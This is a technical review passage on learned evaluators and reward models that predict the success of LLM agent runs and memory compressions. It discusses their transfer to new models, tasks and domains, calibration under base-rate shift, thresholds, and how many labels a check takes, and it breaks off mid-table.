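Xu and colleagues conclude that MemRM generalises partially and remains deployable on a known subset of unfamiliar data. They make no claim outside that subset, and they name the small amount of data as their main limitation. They attribute the low aggregate result to differences between cohorts, which fits the data. But the usable subset consists of cohorts whose outcomes they already knew, and for the new strategies even that subset contains no more signal than chance and selection would produce.

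Xu and colleagues say that versions of MemRM for the separate domains are in progress. At the end of May 2026, the project page listed no such version and no transfer results. No group appears to have published a replication of either transfer test by early December. Xu and colleagues released the model's weights and the held-out coding events, so another group could score new compressions without training anything. Most of the expense would be in obtaining the labels.

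## Results for other trajectory classifiers on new models, tasks and domains

MemRM's two transfer tests were small, and the browsing test changed several things at once. Gill and colleagues ran a larger test that varied the agent model and the benchmark separately. Their classifier, Precog-RM, predicts whether an agent's run of a task succeeded. They trained it on 25 combinations of agent models and benchmarks, and it transferred fairly well to new agent models but badly to new benchmarks.

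### How Precog-RM scores a run

An off-the-shelf embedding model converts the text of each action and each observation into a vector of 3,072 numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. Gill and colleagues train only a small network on top of this model. The network reduces each vector to 128 numbers, passes the sequence through a two-layer transformer, and averages the results into one vector z for the whole run.

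To score a run, Precog-RM needs a few labelled runs of the same task, usually four successes and four failures. The average vector of the successes is the success prototype, c_S, and the average vector of the failures is the failure prototype, c_F. The predicted probability of success depends on the distance to each:

p(success) = exp(−‖z − c_S‖) / [exp(−‖z − c_S‖) + exp(−‖z − c_F‖)]

A run at distance 1 from the success prototype and 2 from the failure prototype gets a success probability of 0.73. Each of the 10,000 training steps draws one task, builds its prototypes, and adjusts the network so that eight other runs of that task move closer to the correct prototype. The network is not trained further on new tasks.

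The data come from τ²-bench, BFCLv3 and AgentClinic. In BFCLv3, agents complete requests by calling software functions, while in AgentClinic an agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini each attempted every task 50 times. Gill and colleagues compute the AUROC within each task and then average over tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot inflate it.

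Training helps Precog-RM on new tasks from a benchmark it has already seen. With four labelled runs of each outcome, its AUROC is 0.92 on τ²-bench, 0.88 on BFCLv3 and 0.78 on AgentClinic. The best conventional classifier fitted to the same eight runs reaches 0.84, 0.81 and 0.73, respectively. With two runs of each outcome, Precog-RM does about as well as the conventional classifiers do with eight of each.

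If an agent solves a task one time in five, collecting four successful labelled runs takes 20 attempts on average, which costs about $8 at MemGym's price for τ²-bench.

### New agent models

The table gives the AUROC on held-out tasks, averaged over the three benchmarks. Italics mark agent models that were absent from the training data.

| Trained on runs by | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-5-mini |
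|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.827 | *0.814* | *0.763* |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | *0.768* | 0.886 | *0.826* |
| GPT-5-mini | *0.776* | *0.820* | 0.861 |
| The other two models | *0.801* | *0.868* | *0.837* |
| All three models | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.863 |

The classifier's average AUROC on an unseen agent model is 0.795 after training on one other model and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 when the training data include the model being scored. The largest drop, from 0.861 to 0.763, occurs when the classifier trains on the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, and scores the weakest, GPT-5-mini.

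Some of the improvement from adding a second model's runs may have come from extra usable tasks. Gill and colleagues credit it to variety alone, because all three models attempted the same tasks. But training used a model's runs on a task only if they included at least eight successes and eight failures. On BFCLv3, 93 tasks met this requirement for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 36 for GPT-5-mini, so adding DeepSeek's runs to GPT-5-mini's gave the classifier tasks it could not otherwise have used.

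As a baseline, Precog-RM with random weights, given the same eight labelled runs, has an average AUROC of 0.771 over the three benchmarks. Training on one other agent model adds 0.024, training on two adds 0.064, and training on all three, including the one being scored, adds 0.094. About two thirds of the benefit of training therefore carries over to a new agent model if the classifier has trained on two others, but only about a quarter if it has trained on one.

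None of these tests varied the memory strategy. Precog-RM might handle a new strategy better than MemRM does, because it takes only actions and observations as input, not the agent's summaries. Changing the summaries from prose to a 17-field form would affect its scores only by changing what the agent does next. A team could test this by building the prototypes from runs under an old strategy and scoring runs of the same tasks under a new one.

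### New domains

On unseen benchmarks, random weights did better than trained weights. Italics again mark combinations whose benchmark was not in the training data. Every version was trained on runs by all three agent models.

| Trained on | τ²-bench | BFCLv3 | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.923 | *0.745* | *0.619* |
| BFCLv3 | *0.763* | 0.879 | *0.617* |
| AgentClinic | *0.796* | *0.777* | 0.793 |
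| The other two benchmarks | *0.816* | *0.763* | *0.623* |
| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

All nine results on unseen benchmarks are 0.10 to 0.18 lower than those of a classifier trained on the benchmark being tested. Gill and colleagues give the largest drop as 0.26 in their text, which does not match their grid. All nine results are also lower than the result for random weights.

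On τ²-bench, classifiers trained on other benchmarks reach an AUROC of 0.763 to 0.816, while a network with random weights reaches 0.829, so the training lowered the result. The random network does well because the embedding model already gives similar actions similar vectors and the network largely preserves those similarities. Eight labelled runs are then enough to separate successes from failures fairly well. Because the classifiers receive labelled runs of the new task, the right baseline is the random network's AUROC rather than 0.5.

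A team entering a new domain would do better with a conventional classifier fitted to eight labelled runs of each task. This classifier reached 0.84 on τ²-bench, 0.81 on BFCLv3 and 0.73 on AgentClinic, higher than any version of Precog-RM trained elsewhere. MemRM receives no labelled examples of the new data, so its equivalent baseline would be the same language model before fine-tuning, given the same input.

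Training probably does this harm by discarding information. The network must reduce 3,072 numbers to 128, and it learns to keep whatever separates success from failure in the training domain. In a smaller experiment consistent with this explanation, Gill and colleagues trained the network on τ²-bench runs by one agent model and tested it on the other two benchmarks. The AUROC was 0.740 with random weights, 0.716 after 800 training steps, 0.687 after 4,000 and 0.661 after 8,000. On new τ²-bench tasks, it stayed at about 0.9 throughout training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise, but the decline is steady.

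Adding a second training benchmark raised the average AUROC on the third by only 0.015, compared with 0.040 for adding a second agent model. A second model works on the same tasks with the same tools, so the actions that lead to success are mostly the same, and the classifier can learn to ignore one model's habits. A second benchmark brings different tools and different ways to fail, so learning to recognise a wrongly exchanged order and a missing function argument may not help the classifier recognise a poor medical interview. The format of the recorded steps also differs between benchmarks, so the domain is not the only thing that changes. Three benchmarks are too few to show whether training on dozens of domains would eventually help with a new one.

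A classifier can still cover several domains if all of them are in its training data. The version trained on all three benchmarks scored within 0.015 of each classifier trained on only one.

### When chance decides the outcome

AgentClinic had the lowest AUROC even for classifiers trained on it. One reason is that the same interview can end in a right or wrong diagnosis depending on which words the agent's model samples in its last turn, and no classifier can predict that from the interview.

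Suppose half of an agent's interviews lead to the right diagnosis with a probability of 0.8 and the other half with a probability of 0.2. A perfect classifier would identify which group each interview belongs to. If we pair every success with every failure, 64% of the pairs have a success from the 0.8 group and a failure from the 0.2 group, and the classifier ranks these correctly. Another 32% have both interviews from the same group and are ties, which each count as 0.5. The remaining 4% are ranked the wrong way round. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and no evaluator can do better on average.

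To measure this limit, Gill and colleagues took 200 AgentClinic runs per agent model, removed the final diagnosis from each, and had the model produce a final diagnosis ten more times.

| Agent model | Runs with the same result all ten times | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 0.887 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 61% | 0.948 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 0.994 |

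The limit depends on the agent as well as the task. If a team validates an evaluator on runs by GPT-5.6-Terra and then applies it to GPT-5-mini, the AUROC could fall by up to 0.11 even if the evaluator works equally well on both. Resampling the last turn takes far less compute than repeating whole runs, so a team can check for this before concluding that an evaluator has failed to transfer.

Precog-RM's AUROC of about 0.62 on AgentClinic is far below all of these limits, so chance does not explain its poor transfer there. Chance also does not fully explain the AUROC of 0.79 for the version trained on AgentClinic. Another cause is that agents can often reach the diagnosis from medical knowledge that never appears in the trajectory. When Gill and colleagues removed the agents' ability to order tests, 62% to 83% of the scenarios showed no confirmed drop in success. They excluded those scenarios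 from their evaluation, but the agents may still rely partly on such knowledge in the rest.

τ²-bench and BFCLv3 have no such limit for complete runs, because the final state of the environment decides the result. Predictions made earlier in a run are different, since chance can still affect every later step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's repeated replays suggest a much lower limit for the harm done by a single compression, with an AUROC of roughly 0.72.

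### Choosing the best of five runs

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has more encouraging results on new tasks. Its 8-billion-parameter reward model estimates how well a run will end. For the training data, an agent explored each task as a branching tree. From each newly reached point, it finished the task several times, and the reward model learned to predict the average result. In use, an agent attempts a task five times and the reward model picks one of the attempts.

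Xia and colleagues first trained a separate reward model on each of three tasks and tested each model on all three. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, ScienceWorld consists of text-based science experiments, and ALFWorld is the set of household tasks that Hathidara also used. The table gives the change in score in percentage points.

| Trained on | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
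| WebShop | +9.04 | +5.73 | +16.34 |
| ALFWorld | −2.14 | +6.98 | −0.11 |
| ScienceWorld | +0.04 | +4.81 | +14.43 |

Four of the six transfers are positive, though one gain is only 0.04 points. The reward model trained on WebShop did better on ScienceWorld than the one trained there. The one trained on ALFWorld did not transfer to either of the other tasks. Xia and colleagues suggest that its signal is too sparse, because ALFWorld records only success or failure while the other two give partial credit. When they fine-tuned the agent instead of a reward model on one task, all six transfers were negative, with losses of 8 to 44 points.

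They then trained one reward model on all three tasks and tested it on six others. The prompted judge in the table is a language model of the same size that chooses among the five runs without reward training. It therefore serves much the same purpose as random weights in the Precog-RM tests.

| Unseen task | Single run | Best of five, prompted judge | Best of five, AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
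| Jericho | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| ToolQuery | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| ToolOperation | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |

AgentRM beats the prompted judge on five of the six tasks, so its training carries over. The comparison with a single run is harder to interpret because the agent always takes the most probable next word in the single run but samples randomly in the five runs, which can make each of them better or worse. On PDDL, a set of planning puzzles, both methods of choosing among the five runs did worse than the single run, perhaps because the five runs were poor. Their average score would be a fairer baseline, since that is what a random choice would achieve.

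The reward model was trained only on runs by a version of Llama-3-8B, but it also improved the overall scores of five other agents, with gains ranging from 2.9 points for Llama-3.2-1B to 12.6 for Llama-3-70B. These scores are averages that include the three training tasks, which account for much of the 70B model's gain. Despite a higher average, Qwen2.5-14B's score on ToolQuery, in which agents look up information with software tools, fell sharply from 80.0 to 48.3. The 70B agent gained 2.7 points on the same task. The reward model can therefore fail on a particular combination of new agent and new task even when it works with other new agents and other new tasks.

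These results don't show that AgentRM could rank memory strategies. Choosing among five runs of one task is easier in one important respect, because an error common to all five doesn't change which one scores highest. But if a strategy's format raises all its scores equally, that strategy may wrongly outrank another, as in the earlier example of two strategies.

Even weak ranking produces visible gains when the agent can try again. If an agent solves a task with probability q and an evaluator with a within-task AUROC of A picks the better of two independent runs, the success rate becomes

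q² + 2q(1 − q)A

For q = 0.5 and A = 0.6, this is 0.55, so an evaluator only slightly better than guessing raises the success rate by five percentage points. Best-of-five selection improves the agent's results but saves no rollouts, because the agent has to complete all five before the reward model chooses. A learned evaluator, however, is supposed to reduce the work of measuring those results.

### Transfer on questions and mathematics

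Reward predictors have also helped in new domains outside agent tasks. In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on answers to general-knowledge and science questions, then used it while training a language model on mathematics. True rewards were available for 20% of the problems, and the predictor supplied the rest. The model averaged 80.8% in mathematics, compared with 77.4% after training on the true rewards alone. In the opposite direction, a predictor trained on mathematics raised the question-answering average from 74.0% to 76.8%.

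However, better scores after training are weak evidence that the predicted rewards were accurate. In a test on a smaller model in the same domain, training on the predicted rewards raised the average score from 62.7% to 68.1%. When Luo and colleagues flipped each predicted reward with 50% probability, which made the rewards random, the score fell by only one point. Most of the gain in that test therefore did not depend on correct predictions, and the same could be true of the gains across domains.

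Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, study a question closer to MemRM's: whether a note stored from earlier tasks will help with the current one. Their estimator, BEAM, estimates the probability that each note will be useful. It learns from real outcomes, with the agent solving the task using all the retrieved notes and then again with each note left out in turn. BEAM improved results on reasoning and code-generation problems, where tasks are easy to repeat. It also keeps learning from new outcomes, so its success is only weak evidence about how well an evaluator can judge unfamiliar data without feedback.

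### Which parts of a trajectory carry the signal

An evaluator is more likely to transfer to a new memory strategy if it relies on features that the strategy doesn't change, and the agent's actions are the most promising candidate. Gill and colleagues tested conventional classifiers that read the average embedding of a run. Those that saw only the agent's actions, or only the environment's responses, did almost as well as those that saw both, and the AUROCs for the two single sources never differed by more than 0.041. With classifiers that first grouped similar steps, the difference reached 0.062. Adding the agent's written reasoning did not help in the one case they tested. Xia and colleagues found something similar when they retrained AgentRM without the agent's reasoning or the environment's responses. Its overall score fell from 61.5 to 58.3, although its score on Maze fell from 80 to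 44.

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. They separated what an agent does from how it does it. One simple classifier received the type of task and a list of the skills used in each run, such as installing a package or running tests. Another received 12 measures of behaviour, including how often the agent repeated itself and whether it checked its work before finishing.

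| Features | AUROC before reinforcement learning | AUROC after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Skills and type of task | about 0.55 | about 0.55 |

Across all repetitions of the analysis, the AUROC for skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.56, so the commands an agent used barely predict whether it succeeded. Behaviour is more informative, but its AUROC appears to compare runs of different tasks, so part of it may reflect difficulty. For example, an agent may repeat itself because its task is hard. The type of task did not predict success, so differences between types are an unlikely explanation, but tasks of one type can still differ greatly in difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested similar features on the early part of a run and found that they lost most of their predictive value when runs of the same task were compared.

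Repetition is a plausible sign of damage from compression, because an agent that has lost its notes often has to redo work. The harm measure in TRACE counts repeated calls for this reason. The link could be weaker under another strategy, such as observation masking, where an agent may need to reread a file even when the run is going well. An evaluator trained on summaries could mistake this for failure.

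A feature can also predict success without causing it. Yao and colleagues found that the two strongest behavioural signals were checking before finishing and repetition, then trained agents with either a reward for checking or a penalty for repetition. The agents checked more and repeated themselves less, but only the penalty for repetition noticeably improved results. An evaluator that relies on checking would therefore give higher scores to an agent that had learned to check its work without solving more tasks.

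Evaluators that read actions require running part of the rollout, because signs such as repetition appear only after the agent has continued for a while. MemRM can judge a compression as soon as the agent proposes its next action.

### General language models as judges of memory

Instead of training a reward model, a team could ask a general language model whether an agent's memory is sound. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,400 pairs of memory records. Each pair shows two ways a model updated its notes while working through the same long text, conversation or writing assignment, and the judge has to pick the better record. Guessing is right half the time, and because both records concern the same input, a judge can't do better by telling easy inputs from hard ones.

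Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 74.8% correct, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 71.6%. The weakest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 38.2%, partly because Tang and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong. Newer models generally did better than older ones, including some that were much larger, so models released since then probably judge more accurately.

The average conceals a large difference between types of flaw. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5 on long texts and conversations:

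| Flaw in the worse record | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Important information missing (two settings) | 91% and 93% |
| Irrelevant information added (two settings) | 48% and 53% |
| Updates skipped, final answer wrong (two memory systems) | 64% and 71% |
| Updates skipped, final answer right (two memory systems) | 46% and 84% |

None of the 13 judges scored above 57% at detecting added irrelevant information. This may matter little in practice, because an agent can still complete its task with a wordy note. Missing information is the more common problem in real summaries, and the judges detected it well. However, the flaws are artificial, as they are in MemRM's training data. Results can also vary greatly between memory systems. In the last row, the same judge looking for the same kind of flaw was slightly below chance on one system's notes and right 84% of the time on the other's.

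Sequential updates were easier to judge than notes that a model had compiled in parallel and then merged. Some judges were less accurate on long contexts. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, became far less accurate at 64,000 tokens or more, a length that many coding runs exceed.

The judges also saw each record's final answer. An evaluator of compression events would have only the notes, because the run is not yet finished. The judges' choices were stable when one answer was right and the other wrong, but when both were right they tended to choose whichever record came first, so swapping the two could change the verdict.

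## Miscalibrated probabilities and thresholds under transfer

An evaluator can pick the best of five runs just by ranking them correctly. To decide whether an agent should keep a particular summary, it also needs a threshold, and a threshold chosen on old data works on new data only if a given score still corresponds to the same probability of SAFE. MemRM's calibration was much worse on new data. Its ECE, the average gap between predicted and observed rates of SAFE, was 0.009 on familiar coding events. Among the events that passed Xu and colleagues' selection rule, it rose to 0.237 on the 87 from browsing and 0.850 on the 44 from new memory strategies.

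### Low scores for safe compressions

Of those 44 events, 42 (95.5%) are SAFE. Xu and colleagues do not report MemRM's average prediction for them, but the ECE nearly determines it. If the predictions were too low in every bin, their average was 0.955 − 0.850 = 0.105. Predictions can be too high only in bins that contain HARMFUL events, and there are only two such events, so the average cannot exceed 0.195.

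SAFE events made up 12.2% of the training corpus, so MemRM's predictions stayed near the old base rate while the true rate was almost eight times as high. Scoring every event 0.122 would have given an ECE of 0.83, slightly better than MemRM's.

The scores average 0.105 over 44 events, so they add up to 4.6 and at most five of them can exceed MemRM's threshold of 0.88. The classifier would have rejected at least 39 of the 44 compressions, including at least 37 of the 42 SAFE ones. Accepting every compression would have been correct in 42 of the 44 cases.

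The direction of the error is unknown for the browsing events, which are evenly split between SAFE and HARMFUL. An ECE of 0.237 could come from an average prediction of 0.26, one of 0.74, or one near 0.5 with individual scores too extreme on both sides. The threshold still separated some events, since the F1 score of 0.747 for HARMFUL implies that MemRM accepted at least about 14 of the 87 compressions.

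### Correcting for the base rate

If only the share of SAFE events has changed, the base-rate correction introduced earlier repairs the probabilities. With π for the share of SAFE events, it is

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

The training odds were 2,280 to 16,357, or 0.139, and the odds among the 44 events are 42 to 2, or 21. The correction therefore multiplies each score's odds by 151, which raises a score of 0.105 (odds of 0.117) to a probability of about 0.95 (odds of 17.7).

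That is almost exactly the observed rate, but the match is no evidence that the correction works. The formula turns any score equal to the old base rate into the new base rate, and MemRM's average score was close to the old base rate. The corrected average also depends on how the scores are spread. If nine in ten events scored 0.01 and the rest 0.96, the average would still be 0.105, but the corrected average would be only 0.64.

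The correction leaves the AUROC within a cohort unchanged because it preserves the order of the scores. For example, 0.05, 0.105 and 0.30 become 0.89, 0.95 and 0.98. The pooled AUROC can change if each cohort gets its own factor. In the earlier invented example, two strategies each had an AUROC of 0.75, but their pooled AUROC was 0.145. If half of the training events were SAFE, correcting each strategy for its own base rate would raise the pooled AUROC to about 0.945. That gain comes entirely from knowing the two base rates, since the AUROC within each strategy stays at 0.75.

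The formula assumes that SAFE and HARMFUL events each look the same to the classifier as they did in training. MemRM's results contradict this. On the held-out coding events, its F1 score for SAFE was 0.861, so at least 76% of SAFE events scored above 0.88. If SAFE events under the new strategies looked the same, about 32 of the 42 would have scored that high, but at most five did if their average score was 0.105. A change in base rate alone would also have left the AUROC near 0.985, but MemRM ranked events almost randomly in most of the strategy cohorts.

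When scores carry no information, every event should get the cohort's base rate, 0.955, as its probability. The correction would instead turn a score of 0.01 into 0.60 and a score of 0.50 into 0.99.

Class weighting also makes it unclear which old base rate to use. A model that perfectly minimises MemRM's class-weighted loss multiplies the true odds by the ratio of the two weights (3.0/0.57, or 5.3), as if 42% of the training events had been SAFE. Using 42% as the old base rate, the correction turns 0.105 into 0.77 instead of 0.95. The in-distribution ECE does not show such a distortion, and was a third of that of a version trained without weights. But most scores there were probably close to 0 or 1, where multiplying the odds by five changes the probability little. A true probability of 0.001 would become 0.005, while one of 0.5 would become 0.84.

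*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested the same correction on an EarlyEval-style evaluator, which stops a run once it predicts success or failure with high confidence. Cao used 4,989 coding runs by ten models, holding out each model in turn from training. Each new base rate was computed from the true outcomes, so the results are a best case for the correction.

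| Predictions | Average excess confidence | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, all agents | 0.106 | 0.042 |
| Success, all agents | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Success, GPT-5-mini | 0.186 | 0.142 |
| Failure, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| Failure, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.111 | 0.105 |

The correction removed more than half of the overall error for failures but hardly helped in the worst cases. When the evaluator predicted that a GPT-5-mini run would succeed, its average confidence was 97%, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. Such large errors were unusual, though. When one trained predictor scored two unseen agents, its corrected error typically differed between them by only 0.02 for success and 0.04 for failure.

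One agent in Cao's data had no failures in the test runs, yet the evaluator predicted failure 25 times, with an average confidence of 96%. With no failures, the new odds of success are infinite and the formula breaks down. MemRM's two kept strategy cohorts come close to having no failures, with one HARMFUL event each. Together they have 42 SAFE events out of 44, which is compatible with a true SAFE rate between 84% and 99%, so the factor of 151 could be as low as 39 or higher than 1,000.

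### What a fixed threshold does on new data

MemRM's threshold of 0.88 was chosen partly so that at least 80% of accepted compressions would be SAFE. That share depends on the base rate of SAFE compressions. Accepting all 44 strategy events already gives 95%, so a threshold strict enough for the training data is far too strict for these events. After the base-rate correction, a threshold of 0.88 corresponds to a raw score of only 0.046.

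On trajectories from Qwen3.6-Thinking, a model that writes out long reasoning, MemRM rejected every compression. Xu and colleagues list this saturation as a known concern and plan to add more styles of reasoning to the training data. They report no labels for these compressions, so it is unclear whether the scores, though all below the threshold, still ranked the compressions correctly. If so, lowering the threshold would fix the problem.

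If a gate rejects every compression, the agent keeps its full context and the memory strategy has no effect, even though rejection looks cautious. In a small online test of MemRM, the median context was 4,139 tokens with compression and 14,322 without it, and a gate that rejects everything loses that reduction. A team also couldn't use acceptance rates to compare strategies, because every rate would be zero.

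Thresholds can also stop triggering on agents that act rather than summarise. Shi and colleagues calibrated EarlyEval on runs by other agents, then applied fixed thresholds to each unseen agent. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.95, where about 95% or more of the predictions that meet the threshold should be right.

| Benchmark and what was new | Success: runs stopped | Success: correct | Failure: runs stopped | Failure: correct |
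|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, model | 20.4% | 93.9% | 14.4% | 96.7% |
| TerminalBench, model | 0.2% | 83.8% | 8.4% | 92.6% |
| TerminalBench, scaffold | 0.6% | 65.6% | 0.8% | 92.7% |
| Toolathlon, model | 0.0% | – | 16.3% | 98.6% |

The accuracy of failure predictions was at most three percentage points below their stated confidence. Success predictions on TerminalBench fell further short, although they covered only about 40 of its 6,757 runs (0.6%). On Toolathlon, a set of tool-use tasks, the evaluator never reached 95% confidence in success. This isn't necessarily an error, because a well-calibrated evaluator should make no such predictions if no partial run justifies that much confidence.

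Raising the threshold does not reliably protect against excess confidence. Cao found that, for GPT-5-mini, the corrected excess confidence grew from 0.11 at a threshold of 0.90 to 0.17 at 0.975.

### Warning signs that need no labels

A team can detect saturation by recording the acceptance rate for each combination of strategy, agent model and application. On the held-out coding events, MemRM accepted roughly one compression in ten. At that rate, 29 independent rejections in a row have a probability under 5%. Because each task contains several compressions, the design effect of 3.5 used earlier raises the number of events needed to about 100. Saturation should be detectable much sooner on natural summaries. If three quarters of them are SAFE and the classifier accepts 76% of those, at least 57% should pass, so four independent rejections in a row would already be suspicious.

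A low acceptance rate may also mean that a strategy is harmful, so the team should look at the whole distribution of scores. If only the base rate has changed, the new histogram must be a mixture of the training histograms for SAFE and HARMFUL events, in different proportions. A cohort whose scores bunch between 0.3 and 0.6, where few training events of either class scored, cannot come from such a mixture. Almost identical scores for every event are another bad sign, because they give little basis for ranking the events.

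The same reasoning gives a way of estimating the base rate without labels. If the classifier accepts a share t of SAFE events and a share f of HARMFUL ones on the old data, and a share a of all events in the new cohort, then

π_new = (a − f) / (t − f)

With t = 0.80, f = 0.01 and an acceptance rate of 40%, the estimate is 49% SAFE. This method works when the two classes look as they did before, but it can fail badly when they don't. On the 44 strategy events, an acceptance rate of at most 5 in 44 would give an estimate of at most 15% SAFE, although the true share is 95%. Under complete saturation, the estimate is zero or below. Using these estimates in the base-rate correction would leave the scores about as low as they were or push them lower.

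None of these checks can detect concept shift. In the earlier webmail example, a summary without the list of handled items could get the same score as it would in a code repository, and the histogram would look normal.

### Recalibrating with labels

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled examples:

p = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

Here s is the raw score, logit(s) is the logarithm of its odds, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The base-rate correction is the special case a = 1 with b equal to the logarithm of the factor, which is 5.0 for MemRM's 44 events. Temperature scaling is the special case b = 0, where a is one divided by the temperature.

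With b fixed at zero, temperature scaling can only move scores towards or away from 0.5, so a score of 0.105 stays below 0.5 at every temperature. If all of MemRM's scores on the 44 events were below 0.5, temperature scaling could lower its ECE only to about 0.45.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested agents on HLE, a set of very hard expert questions. The token probabilities of an agent's last step had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.686, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.436, probably because the agents rarely answered correctly and the right confidence was far below 0.5. A logistic regression on 48 features of the token probabilities across the whole run had an ECE of 0.031. Its AUROC was only 0.644, compared with 0.604 for the raw confidence, so it mostly improved the scale of the probabilities, not how well they separated correct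 answers from incorrect ones. A version trained on several datasets also had the lowest ECE on GAIA, which it was not trained on. Calibration can therefore transfer to new tasks, at least for an evaluator that reads the agent's own token probabilities.

Isotonic regression fits the best function that never decreases, without assuming a fixed curve. Applied to the six invented events of evaluator P, it replaces the scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 with 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The third and fourth events were in the wrong order, so the method assigns both the average of their labels. It also assigns the other four probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 from only six labels, which is why it needs far more data than Platt scaling.

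| Repair | What it needs | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate estimated without labels | Unlabelled scores and the old acceptance rates for each class | Any change in how the classes look |
| Base rate estimated from labels | A random sample of labelled events | Scores that shifted differently within a class |
| Temperature scaling | A few labels | Scores on the wrong side of 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | A few dozen labels, with enough of both classes | The order of the scores |
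| Isotonic regression | Several hundred labels | The order of the scores, except by merging neighbours into ties |

Platt scaling can reverse the order if the fitted a is negative. On the cohort where MemRM's AUROC was 0.27, this would amount to the reversal that Xu and colleagues tried, and it would likewise need to be confirmed on new events. When the ranking is useless, these methods can at best give every event the base rate, as evaluator R did in the earlier example. Labels are then better used to train a new classifier, such as one fitted to a few runs of each task, because it can change the order.

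The labelled sample should include summaries that the threshold would reject. If the agent continues only from accepted summaries, ordinary use produces no outcomes for rejected ones, and no outcomes at all if the threshold rejects every summary.

The labels must also measure what the team wants to predict. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, argues that knowing the expert's action at each step is not enough to calibrate a predictor of success. In one example it constructs, every run succeeds even though the model gives its action a probability of only 0.5. By the same argument, labels that record whether a compression changed the agent's next action can't calibrate a forecast of whether the agent will solve the task.

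### How many labels a calibration check takes

A reliability plot compares the observed share of SAFE events in each bin with the average prediction. Estimating that share to within ±0.10 with 95% confidence takes about 96 independent events if the share is near 50% and about 35 if it is near 90%. Five bins therefore need between 170 and 480 labels, which would cost about $360 to $1,000 at MemGym's price for coding rollouts. More labels are needed if several events come from each task.

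Detecting a gross error takes far fewer labels. If the average prediction is 0.105 and nine of the first ten labelled events are SAFE, the predictions are clearly far too low.

With 44 events the ECE cannot measure anything finer. Suppose an evaluator gives every event a score of 0.955, the observed rate. With a single bin its ECE is 0. With eleven bins of four events each, it is 0.07 if the two HARMFUL events fall into different bins and 0.08 if they fall into the same one. The figure of 0.850 is less sensitive to binning, because when all bins err in the same direction the ECE equals the difference between the average score and the observed rate. It would be hard to show with the same 44 events that a repair had worked.

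The browsing figure is noisier because, with 87 balanced events in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated evaluator with predictions near 0.5 would have an ECE of about 0.13 by chance.

### Scoring a whole trajectory of forecasts

An evaluator that updates its forecast at every step needs a measure that covers all of them. Raghu and colleagues propose the Trajectory Proper Score, a weighted sum over the T steps of a run:

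TPS = Σ w_t · S(F_t, Y)

F_t is the forecast probability of success at step t, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and S is a strictly proper score, meaning that its expected value is highest only when the forecast equals the true probability. The main choice for S is the logarithmic score, log F_t after a success and log(1 − F_t) after a failure. By default, the weights fall steadily from the first step to the last.

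For a three-step run, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the forecasts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and the run fails, the score is −1.49. A constant forecast of 0.5 would score −0.69. The falling forecasts moved in the right direction, but their early overconfidence lowered the score more than the last forecast raised it.

Raghu and colleagues applied the trajectory score to 201 τ²-bench runs by Gemma 4 31B, which mostly stated confidences near 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Platt scaling changed the AUROC by only −0.010 but raised the score by 5.67 nats (natural-log units). Much of that gain may come from failed runs in which the model stated a confidence of 1.00, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Platt scaling corrected the scale of the probabilities, but the recalibrated confidences scored only 0.008 nats above a forecast that always gave the base rate, so they held almost no information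 about individual runs.

The score can also include runs that hit a step limit before reaching an outcome. In WebShop this happened in 145 of 308 runs. The exact version of the method weights both possible outcomes by the probability of success at the point where the run stopped, while the simple version counts the run as a failure. Both assume that the limit was unrelated to how the run was going. Raghu and colleagues warn that this assumption is wrong when a monitor stops a run because the run looks likely to fail, which is how a team would use a learned evaluator to save money.

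## Combining the classifier with a small number of real rollouts

A team comparing memory strategies needs to know how often each strategy's compressions are SAFE, which doesn't require a correct verdict on every compression. It can estimate that rate with a biased classifier if it also runs the agent a few dozen times to measure the bias. Without those runs, the classifier can rank the strategies in the wrong order.

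### How a gate can pick the worse strategy

Suppose a team uses a learned evaluator as a gate that accepts only compressions scoring above a threshold. The team ranks strategies by the share of their compressions that the gate accepts. The gate's training data included strategy B but not strategy A, which is new.

| | Strategy A (new) | Strategy B (familiar) |
|---|---|---|
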